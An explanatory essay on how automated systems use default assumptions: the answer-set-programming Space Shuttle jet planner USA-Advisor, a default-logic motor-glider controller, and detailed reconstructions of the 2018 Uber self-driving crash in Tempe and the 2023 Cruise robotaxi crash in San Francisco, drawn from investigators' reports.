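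The two rankings are hard to combine because Boutilier treats their scales as incomparable: a user who says that one outcome is worse than another has not said how much worse. The system therefore cannot maximize expected utility. It can instead use maximin, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, or maximax, choosing the action whose best outcome is best.

In the car example, a driver who follows maximin will always check, because the worst result of assuming the car works is worse than checking it. That result is a crash if harm is possible, and otherwise wasted packing followed by a check anyway. A driver who follows maximax will never check, because the best result is that the car works and nobody has spent time examining it. Neither strategy uses the probability of failure or distinguishes a harm of 10 from a harm of 10,000.

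Using the normality ranking to exclude abnormal worlds first does not solve this. If the driver considers only the normal worlds, in which the car works, both strategies recommend skipping the check, however terrible the abnormal worlds are. If the driver also considers the abnormal worlds, maximin again recommends checking, however rare those worlds are. Bonet and Geffner propose a related model with simple rules, high probabilities and ranked preferences, in which reasons for and against an action interact. The preferences are lexicographic, so a lower-ranked one matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied.

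Boutilier lists the trade-off between probability and utility as a problem still under investigation, and describes a non-numerical counterpart to the value of information, which measures how much an observation could improve a decision. This second idea may be more useful for a system that can check or ask. A hospital may be unable to quantify the risk of an allergic reaction but still know that asking the patient takes ten seconds and that the answer would change the prescription.

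## The Space Shuttle advisor: defaults written as rules

USA-Advisor is a program that plans how to get propellant to the Space Shuttle's steering jets after valves, switches or circuits have failed. It assumes that every component works unless someone has reported a fault, and that everything stays as it was unless something has changed it. *An A-Prolog Decision Support System for the Space Shuttle* (Nogueira, Balduccini and colleagues, 2001) introduced the system, and *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems* (Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira) describes its rules and tests in detail.

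The jets belong to the Reaction Control System, which manoeuvres the Shuttle in orbit. It has 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves, 33 switches and around 160 computer commands. (Balduccini's 2005 doctoral dissertation puts the number of commands at about 40.) Before a manoeuvre, the astronauts flip switches to open a path from the tanks to the right jets. They normally look up the sequence in a manual, but a jammed switch can make that sequence useless, and there are too many combinations of faults to prepare for each one. Flight controllers on the ground then have to find a new sequence with no dangerous side effects. NASA wanted a planning program to take no more than 20 minutes.

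A controller tells USA-Advisor which faults are present and which manoeuvre the Shuttle must perform. The program can check a plan the controller has written or search for one itself.

### Rules with "not"

The system's rules are in A-Prolog, a language for answer set programming. In this style of programming, one writes down what is true of a problem instead of the steps for solving it. A separate program, the solver, then looks for coherent sets of conclusions, which are known as answer sets. A typical rule is:

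ValveOpen ← SwitchOpen, not ValveStuck

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The word "not" means that the program has no reason to believe what follows it. So if the switch is open and the program has no reason to believe that the valve is stuck, it concludes that the valve is open. In Reiter's notation this would be the default SwitchOpen : ¬ValveStuck / ValveOpen.

A-Prolog also has the ordinary negation ¬, for statements known to be false. Programmers can therefore apply the closed-world assumption to some matters and not others. USA-Advisor applies it to faults. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* gives the rule as ¬faulty(C) ← not may_be_faulty(C), which means a component C works if there is no evidence that it may be faulty.

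If no rule contains "not", finding the answer set is easy. One starts with the facts and applies the rules until they yield nothing new. With "not", one has to guess the result and check it, much as with Reiter's extensions:

1. Guess a set of conclusions, S.
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in S.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the rules that remain.
4. Apply these rules to the facts until they yield nothing new. If the result is exactly S, then S is an answer set.

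### One switch, one valve and one fault

Suppose that a switch controls a valve between a tank and a jet. Both are closed at time 0, when an astronaut flips the switch to open. Five rules, simplified from those in the system, determine what is true at time 1:

1. SwitchOpen₁ ← Flip₀, not SwitchStuck
2. ValveOpen₁ ← SwitchOpen₁, not ValveStuck
3. JetReady₁ ← ValveOpen₁
4. SwitchClosed₁ ← SwitchClosed₀, not SwitchOpen₁
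5. ValveClosed₁ ← ValveClosed₀, not ValveOpen₁

Rules 4 and 5 express persistence: a closed switch or valve stays closed unless something opens it. The real program needs only one such rule for all properties that persist, plus a matching rule for their negations:

holds(L, T+1) ← holds(L, T), not ¬holds(L, T+1), not non_inertial(L)

If L is true at step T and nothing implies that it is false at step T+1, it is still true at T+1. The last condition exempts properties such as leaking, which the program recomputes at each step.

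With no fault reported, one can guess that the switch and valve are open at time 1 and the jet is ready. This guess deletes rules 4 and 5. Rules 1 to 3 then yield exactly what the guess added to the facts, so the guess is an answer set. If one guesses instead that the switch opens but the valve stays closed, rule 2 remains and yields an open valve. This contradicts the guess, so the guess is not an answer set.

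Now add the fact ValveStuck. It deletes rule 2, and the conclusions change:

| At time 1 | No fault reported | Valve reported stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The switch is open | Concluded | Still concluded |
| The valve is open | Concluded | Withdrawn |
| The jet is ready | Concluded | Withdrawn |
| The valve is closed | Not concluded | Concluded, by persistence |

The report is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason to think that the valve opened. The program then uses the persistence rule to conclude that the valve did not open, so it can infer that the jet is not ready without being told.

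To find a plan, the program adds a rule that allows at most one action per subsystem at each step, and a constraint that rejects every answer set in which the required jets are not ready. Each remaining answer set contains a plan. With more than 200 possible actions, this search was too slow at first. To speed it up, the program divides the search among the forward, left and right parts of the jet system and uses rules of thumb, such as never repeating an action. In some cases the division alone cut the time to find a five-step plan from a few hours to a few seconds, though it can miss a few rare, undesirable plans.

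### Unlikely assumptions as a last resort

In the example, the program learns about the fault from its user. Balduccini and Gelfond (2003), in *Logic Programs with Consistency-Restoring Rules*, extended A-Prolog so that a program could also infer a fault from unexpected observations. Their language, CR-Prolog, adds consistency-restoring rules, or cr-rules, such as:

ValveStuck +←

This rule lets the program assume that the valve is stuck, but only if the ordinary rules give no consistent set of conclusions. The program then uses only the cr-rules it needs, so leaving out any of them would bring the contradiction back.

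Suppose nobody has reported a fault, but after the astronaut flips the switch, telemetry shows that the valve is still closed. The ordinary rules imply that it is open. A constraint forbids conclusions that contradict observations, so the program has no answer set. If it also has cr-rules for a stuck valve and a stuck switch, it finds two explanations, one for each fault. If telemetry then shows that the switch moved, the program withdraws the stuck-switch explanation.

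The advisor will not suggest that two parts are stuck if one fault is enough to explain the observations. This is sensible when faults are rare and independent, but it can mislead controllers when one event has damaged several parts.

Programmers can also rank cr-rules. In the 2003 paper's example, a bulb stays dark after someone closes a switch, because either the bulb has blown or a power surge has damaged the circuit. The program ranks the blown bulb first unless there is a storm. Given that the bulb is intact, it concludes that there was a surge but leaves open whether there was a storm. Balduccini and Gelfond contrast this with a method that adds up numerical penalties, which would assume a storm because a surge carries a lower penalty during a storm. They consider that assumption unjustified. However, if storms cause surges, a surge is some evidence of a storm, and their program does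 not use that evidence.

*Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) later added probabilities to the Shuttle work. The program first uses the ordinary rules to find the components that might explain an observation, then looks for the most probable combination of faults. This was fast for up to two faults and much slower for three.

### Choosing between risky plans

CR-Prolog can also express what a plan should avoid if possible. The crossfeed lets the left and right jets share propellant, but using it can leave their tanks unbalanced. A constraint forbids the crossfeed, and a cr-rule lifts the ban when no other plan works. Similar rules discourage computer commands, which normally require controllers to prepare a software patch and send it to the Shuttle. Such problems typically have many possible exceptions, but a solution needs few of them. *SPARC* (2013) tested later solvers on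 four such problems and counted more than 1,200 cr-rules, of which a solution needed fewer than nine.

Balduccini, in *USA-Smart*, describes a successor to USA-Advisor that uses these rules and sometimes declines to choose a plan. Suppose that leaks prevent the left jets from using their own tanks, and that only two plans remain:

- The first uses computer commands to draw propellant from the Shuttle's main orbital engines. That propellant cannot be returned, and the engines are critical for a safe re-entry.
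- The second has the crew repair damaged switches and then use the crossfeed. Such repairs can take a very long time and may cause short circuits.

One preference permits taking the engines' propellant only if no plan can use the crossfeed. Another permits repairs only if no plan can use computer commands. If one plan uses the crossfeed but needs repairs, and another uses computer commands but takes the engines' propellant, each rules out the other and the program returns neither. Balduccini defends this result, arguing that a flight controller would have to consider the rest of the mission, about which the program has no data.

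For less dangerous choices, the programmer can write weaker preferences. When these conflict, the program drops them and may return either plan. One such preference is to send propellant to a slightly damaged jet rather than through a valve that is stuck open. Neither is especially dangerous, but if the stuck valve is the only one in the path, nobody can shut off the flow quickly in an emergency. The programmer has to decide in advance which conflicts are serious enough to make the program abstain, because the rules contain no probabilities or sizes of loss that the program could use to decide.

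### Speed, plan quality and delivery

Balduccini and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 random problems, each with a manoeuvre, three to ten mechanical faults and up to seven electrical ones. The planner took 11 seconds per problem on average and exceeded NASA's 20-minute limit twice. A later talk, summarised in *AppLP* (2017), gives one to two minutes for hard cases, which understates the slowest runs.

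The planner found no plan of ten steps or fewer for 976 of the problems, almost half. This happened in 7 out of 200 problems with three mechanical faults and no electrical ones, and in 177 out of 200 with ten mechanical and three electrical faults. The manoeuvre may still have been possible in some of these cases, because a longer plan might have worked, the program stopped any single search after ten minutes, and the division into subsystems can make it miss a few solutions. Withholding a plan could therefore lead controllers to give up a manoeuvre that was possible.

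The researchers then ran the same problems with two CR-Prolog planners, one of which also ranked the crossfeed against computer commands:

| Planner | Average time | Runs over 20 minutes | Uses of the crossfeed or computer commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Prolog | 11 seconds | 2 | 3,089 |
| CR-Prolog, no ranking | 238 seconds | 43 | 119 |
| CR-Prolog, with ranking | 246 seconds | 46 | Total not given; crossfeed uses fell from 86 to 56 |

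The unranked CR-Prolog planner also cut the total number of actions from 8,102 to 6,507. Its plans were much better but took about 20 times as long to find. When time is short, a controller might do well to get a plan from the fast planner first and use the remaining minutes to look for a better one.

Nogueira wrote in *Building knowledge systems in A-Prolog* that the system was "now in the hands of United Space Alliance", the company that oversaw the Shuttle's operation and partly funded the research. The company's programmers were building a graphical interface for controllers and modelling other systems of the Shuttle and the International Space Station. The published accounts do not mention controllers using the program on a mission, a plan they rejected, or an error in operation, and they do not compare its plans with those of experienced controllers. The tests therefore show how fast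 the program was and how economical its plans were, but not how often a plan would have failed on the real Shuttle.

### What "provably correct" covers

In *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems*, Balduccini and Gelfond describe the plans as "provably correct". They suggest that such a program could even serve as a control system on future spacecraft, because its reasoning modules can be shown mathematically to work.

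Balduccini's dissertation proves that the answer sets of a planning program correspond exactly to the plans that achieve the goal, provided that actions have predictable effects and the program has complete information about the initial state. This rules out a whole class of programming errors, but the program's description of the Shuttle may still be wrong. Balduccini and Gelfond acknowledge that only experts on the Shuttle can vouch for the rules about what its parts do. They were also still working on a proof that all the modules fitted together correctly.

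The requirement of complete information is hard to meet because nobody inspects all 66 valves before each manoeuvre. USA-Advisor fills the gaps by default, assuming that a valve is closed and working unless it has information to the contrary. The proof therefore shows only that the plan works in the assumed state. If the valve in the earlier example is stuck and nobody knows, "flip the switch" is still a provably correct plan, but it will not make the jet ready.

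*Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* gives 0.0002 as an example probability that a valve is stuck. If this applied independently to each of the 66 valves, at least one would be stuck about 1.3 per cent of the time. Most plans depend on only some of the valves, so their risk from stuck valves would be lower.

The harm from such an error depends on the fault. If controllers learn from telemetry before the manoeuvre that a valve is stuck closed, they can report the fault and ask for another plan, and they lose only some time. If propellant escapes through an unreported leak, it stays lost even if the program later withdraws its assumption that the valve was sound.

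The model omits some faults. The published rules treat the helium tanks, which pressurize the fuel and oxidizer, as always pressurized. The plumbing rules cover only leaking valves, damaged jets and stuck valves, so a controller who learned that a helium tank had lost pressure could not enter that fault unless a programmer changed the rules. In the dissertation, Balduccini recognises the general problem that engineers may know exactly how a circuit works normally and still be unable to describe everything it might do when faulty.

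*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes Vista, another program for the Shuttle's engines and jets, which dealt with uncertainty more directly than USA-Advisor. A version of Vista entered service at Mission Control in 1993. It calculated the probabilities of faults from live telemetry, allowing for possible sensor failures, and then ranked actions by expected utility, including the harm from delay. During an engine firing, continuing with a failing engine can destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early can force it to ditch in the ocean. USA-Advisor finds a sequence of valve operations once its user has discovered the faults. A program like Vista could help the user discover them.

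### A default-logic controller for a motor-glider

In *An Implementation of a Non-monotonic Logic* (2019), Vilchis Medina, Siegel and colleagues used Reiter's default logic to write 113 piloting rules for a motor-glider, a glider with its own engine. The program ran on a 1 GHz computer that used 0.8 watts. In one test it took about 1.5 seconds to find 13 extensions. A glider flying at 90 km/h covers about 38 metres in that time, so the program would have much less time to correct a mistake than controllers with a 20-minute limit.

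Its extensions are alternative actions the pilot might take. In the paper's take-off example, the glider is level, with low speed and altitude and its motor off. Two defaults apply because the altitude is low, one for starting the motor and one for leaving it off. The program finds five extensions. The authors pick the one that starts the motor and pulls back on the yoke, because it leads to take-off. Three of the others leave the motor off, and the remaining one produces level flight.

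The defaults are all meant to be normal, which guarantees at least one extension. The program therefore cannot signal a conflict by returning nothing, as USA-Smart can, and it needs a separate method for choosing among the extensions. The researchers were still working on that method and reported no flight test.

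## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: conclusions revised until it was too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed at least half a dozen times its conclusion about what she was, and it identified the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

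The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was dark, but the street was lit. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

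### Where the software expected things to go

The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined the object's goal, meaning where such things normally go. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, its earlier positions, to predict its path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the defaults:

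- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane follows that lane.
- An "other" object has no goal and stays where it is. It counts as an obstacle only if it is directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk has no goal either. The software could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

The first of these is a normal default in Reiter's sense, Vehicle : FollowsLane / FollowsLane, and it is right nearly all the time. The third had exceptions that ATG knew about. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and ATG trained them for this with motorised dummies, but its software had no goal to assign to such pedestrians.

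### From detection to impact

Herzberg was walking in front of the car, from the central reservation towards the right-hand kerb. The car was in the right-hand lane. The table shows what the software concluded at each step.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Default behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way | None applied yet |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | Unknown objects stay where they are |
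| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | An object with a new label has no history, so no known movement |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Vehicles follow their lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | Whichever default goes with the current label |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Bicycles follow their lane |
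| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Unknown objects stay where they are |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Bicycles follow their lane |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the right side of the object. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so this would have taken the car towards where she was heading. The plan made sense only for a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

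At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally predicted a collision because she was already in the car's lane. It still classified her as a cyclist and had never predicted that she would cross the road.

The software never applied the default about pedestrians because it never labeled her a pedestrian. The NTSB is not quite consistent about why. It blames the absence of a crosswalk in one passage, but in another it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* takes the stronger reading, that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. On either reading, the software would have needed her earlier positions as well as the right label to assign her a goal.

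### What each new label threw away

The software was right to withdraw the false label "vehicle". But whenever it changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's tracking history to predict its path, so it treated the pedestrian as if she had just appeared.

Research on retracting conclusions had long offered a better method. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, described a system that, like Reiter's travel planner, re-examines only the beliefs that depended on the one that changed. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, adds that one should keep a belief as long as an independent justification for it remains. Information takes effort to acquire, so a revision should lose as little of it as possible.

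Applied to Herzberg, the method gives the following result when the label "vehicle" turns out to be wrong:

| Belief | What it rests on | Ideal retraction | Uber's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is a vehicle | The classifier | Withdraw | Withdrew |
| It will follow its lane | The label | Withdraw | Withdrew |
| It was at these places at these times | Sensor measurements | Keep | Stopped using |
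| It is moving across the road | The measured places and times | Keep | Lost |

Her change in position did not depend on whether the system labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Judging from the lane widths the NTSB gives, she moved about 7 metres sideways between the first detection and when she entered the car's lane.

That movement was also the best available defeater. It was a reason to believe the opposite of "it stands still" and to doubt "it follows its lane". Each time the label changed, the software ignored the history and so discarded the evidence against the default it was about to apply.

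The lost history does not explain everything. The NTSB's timeline lists only changes, and there are none between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact. For that second, the software kept the label "bicycle" and could use her recent positions. She walked roughly a metre and a half across the lane in that time, but the software kept predicting that she would travel along it. The default assumption about lanes apparently outweighed a second of movement across the lane, although the NTSB cautions that path prediction also relied on many factors it does not list.

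Neither NTSB document explains why ATG designed the software to drop the history. One possible reason is that a label may change because the sensors have picked up a different object, in which case the old positions would mislead. But a change of label is a poor test of whether the object is the same, because someone walking beside a bicycle can look like several things in quick succession.

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, start from the opposite default, that objects persist. Their tracker uses answer set programming, as the Shuttle advisor did. In their main example, a car turning right hides a cyclist, who then reappears. The tracker maintains the cyclist's identity throughout and looks for an event that explains the disappearance, such as one object passing behind another or a missed detection. They tested it on standard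 tracking datasets, so it is unknown how it would have handled Herzberg, but it is designed to use the kind of evidence that Uber's software dropped. A Cruise robotaxi also failed to use such evidence in 2023, when it lost track of a pedestrian who had probably just been hit, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

The classifier's repeated switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object was also informative, because it was an undercutting defeater for any path derived from those labels. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) makes the related argument that automated cars need to reason about how inaccurate their own perception is, which this car could not do. A cautious response would have been to slow down gently until the label settled. How often that would have slowed the car unnecessarily depends on how often labels wavered in ordinary driving, which the NTSB does not report.

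### One second without braking

ATG had limited how hard the software could brake. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, and its rate of change, called jerk, could not exceed 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the software classed the situation as an emergency.

In an emergency, the software suppressed its planned braking for one second, a delay ATG called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. IEEE Spectrum reports that the car alerted the operator at the same time, but according to the NTSB, the alert came only when the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

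ATG told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that did not exist. The worry was reasonable, because braking hard unnecessarily makes a rear-end crash more likely. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking.

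Vision Systems Design's *Software reportedly at fault in Uber's fatal self-driving accident* (2018) summarises how reporters at the time described the trade-off between ride comfort and caution. Software that is too cautious gives a slow, jerky ride because it brakes for harmless or imaginary objects, while software tuned the other way gives a smooth ride but occasionally ignores something real. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* relays a report that the team had instructions to reduce sudden braking and swerving.

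Those early press reports suggested that the software had seen Herzberg and dismissed her as a false positive, like a plastic bag blowing over the road. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* concludes that the leaks in general compared badly with the NTSB's final report. In the NTSB's account, most of the delay came from the software predicting that she would stay out of the car's way. The concern about false alarms added only the one second in which the software suppressed braking after it had predicted a collision.

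Action suppression was a judgment about the harm from error, and its default was that the alarm was false. If the alarm was false, withholding that conclusion and braking would cause a jolt and perhaps a rear-end collision. If the alarm was real, wrongly concluding that it was false and not braking could kill someone. If the second loss is 1,000 times the first, the software should brake whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If the ratio is only 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent.

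A delay could therefore be justified only if nearly all such alarms were false and a second of checking could reveal which ones. The NTSB does not report the share of false alarms or how often a second of checking would identify them. The rule was not based on either figure, because it imposed the same one-second delay in every emergency, however strong the evidence.

A moving car has no neutral way to wait. In the hospital, a program that waits for more information postpones the injection, but this car covered nearly 19 metres during the second its software spent checking. For that second, it was acting on the default that the road was clear.

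### The rule against braking only to lessen a crash

When the second ended, the software would brake up to its braking limits if that could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

Together with action suppression, this rule allowed emergency braking in few cases. A situation counted as an emergency only if avoiding the collision already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second without braking, it would require even more. The software could therefore brake hard only if something changed during that second, for example if the person moved out of the way or the operator slowed the car.

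The rule also implied that hitting someone at 20 mph is no better than hitting them at 40. The risk of false alarms justifies this rule less well than it justifies the delay, since the software had just spent a second checking that the hazard was real. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in an experimental system that is expected to make errors. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking to make a crash less severe, and found that this combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

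### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have achieved

The NTSB does not estimate how fast the car would have been going if it had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, so the estimates below are calculated from the NTSB's recorded speeds: 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) at 1.2 seconds before impact, 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds, and 39.0 mph (17.4 m/s) at 0.02 seconds and on impact. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn. Averaging the speed over each interval puts the car 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began.

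If the car had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed v on reaching Herzberg would follow from:

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 61, so v ≈ 7.8 m/s

The jerk limit changes the result greatly. At 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the car would have reached her after about 1.23 seconds. By then it would have lost 2.5 × 1.23², or about 3.8 m/s, leaving it at 15.5 m/s. Counting the slight braking already under way lowers this to about 14 m/s.

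| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her | Share of the actual impact energy |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) | 100% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (the limits at the time) | 15.5 m/s (35 mph) | 79% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the later jerk limit) | 10.4 m/s (23 mph) | 36% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 7.8 m/s (18 mph) | 20% |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 1.6 metres short | 0% |

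The last row uses the average deceleration that Tempe police found the car capable of on that road. Brakes take time to reach full force, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6 metres. The same method puts the car 76 metres away at 3.9 seconds before impact, close to the NTSB's figure of 243 feet (74 metres). The estimates leave out Herzberg's movement. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and she would have walked a little further across its path.

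Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped only a little while the jerk limit remained. The time lost before the emergency mattered more. Under the same limits on braking and jerk, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, and it was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path one second earlier, the car could have stopped without breaking any of ATG's rules. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

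### The operator and the company

ATG's emergency design also relied on the default assumption that the operator was watching the road. But phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

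The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. ATG could have found out that its assumption was unsafe, because a camera in each car recorded the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. In autumn 2017, it went from two people in each car to one.

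The NTSB's statement of probable cause has three parts:

- The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip.
- ATG contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture.
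- Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The statement includes the software's predictions under ATG's failure to assess risks rather than as a separate cause, because the NTSB expects an experimental system to make mistakes and holds the developer responsible for limiting the resulting harm.

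In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with the NTSB that repeating the same route dozens of times made a loss of vigilance inevitable, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The NTSB's own findings give his objection some support. The agency described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Still, in streaming a programme, she deliberately broke a rule she had been taught. Both points count against ATG's default, because an operator's attention is likely to drift even if she follows every rule, and some operators won't follow the rules.

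The operator was also the only remaining backup. Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the result optimistic, but a track test by the British research centre Thatcham also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

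In Volvo's simulation the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. At that point the two systems differed mainly in how they were designed to respond.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes a chain of failures in which misclassification, disabled emergency braking and an inattentive operator compounded one another. According to Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber's ATG was not criminally liable, and ATG settled a civil case with Herzberg's family.

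### What Uber changed

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each of the rules that had failed:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path.
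- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency. ATG had shortened the delay in stages, testing the effects, before removing it.
- It braked even when it could only lessen the impact, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. ATG moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking command would take priority.

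ATG also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. If the default assumption that the operator was watching the road was false, the company could now find out in time to act. It also set up a separate safety department and began introducing a formal system for managing risk.

ATG ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but ATG ran the test itself, and only on the crash it had already used to revise the software.

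ATG also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. This suggests the delay had been less useful than its designers thought, though the evidence comes from driving at up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software has more time to check a hazard before it has to brake hard. The lower speed limit made wrong conclusions less dangerous, whether or not the software's predictions had improved.

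## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a fallback used in the wrong case

Uber's car in Tempe was meant to hand control to its driver when something went wrong. A car with nobody in it cannot do that, so it needs a fallback, an action the software takes by default when normal driving cannot continue. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco whose usual fallback was to pull over. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled over while she was underneath it.

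### Why a robotaxi pulls over

A fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* points out that this means only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible.

Cruise commissioned an analysis of the crash from the engineering firm Exponent and published it with redactions (Cruise, 2024). The analysis lists the five levels Cruise used to grade its cars' malfunctions. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift or its trip. With a more serious one, it pulled over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. It stopped quickly in its lane only if it lost all of that system.

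Stopping in a lane came last because other drivers may run into the car, and it may block an ambulance. Wiacek (2026) examined 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. The most frequent were rear-end, angle and sideswipe crashes while the automated vehicle was stopped or slowing. These figures cover ordinary stops in traffic, so they do not measure the danger of an unexpected stop in mid-lane. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, described a pattern of driverless cars blocking ambulances and firefighters. San Francisco had made similar complaints about Cruise before the crash, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* suggests that these complaints encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly.

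According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car pulled over after many collisions and stayed where it was after others. The response depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe the impact seemed.

### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green at Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, facing oncoming traffic. The table gives the sequence from Exponent's analysis, with times measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

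| Seconds | What happened | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking | Tracked both, but had not considered that they might collide |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Did not brake |
| −0.3 | She lay in the car's path | Classified her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car was travelling at 19.1 mph | Began to brake and steer because something occupied the space ahead |
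| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Continued to brake |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Selected a pullover, not an emergency stop |
| 1.83 | The car moved off again | Began the pullover |
| 3.8 | A wheel slipped because her body resisted the car's motion | Recorded a traction control event |
| 5.8 | The wheels had turned by different amounts | Entered a degraded state and began to stop |
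| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | |

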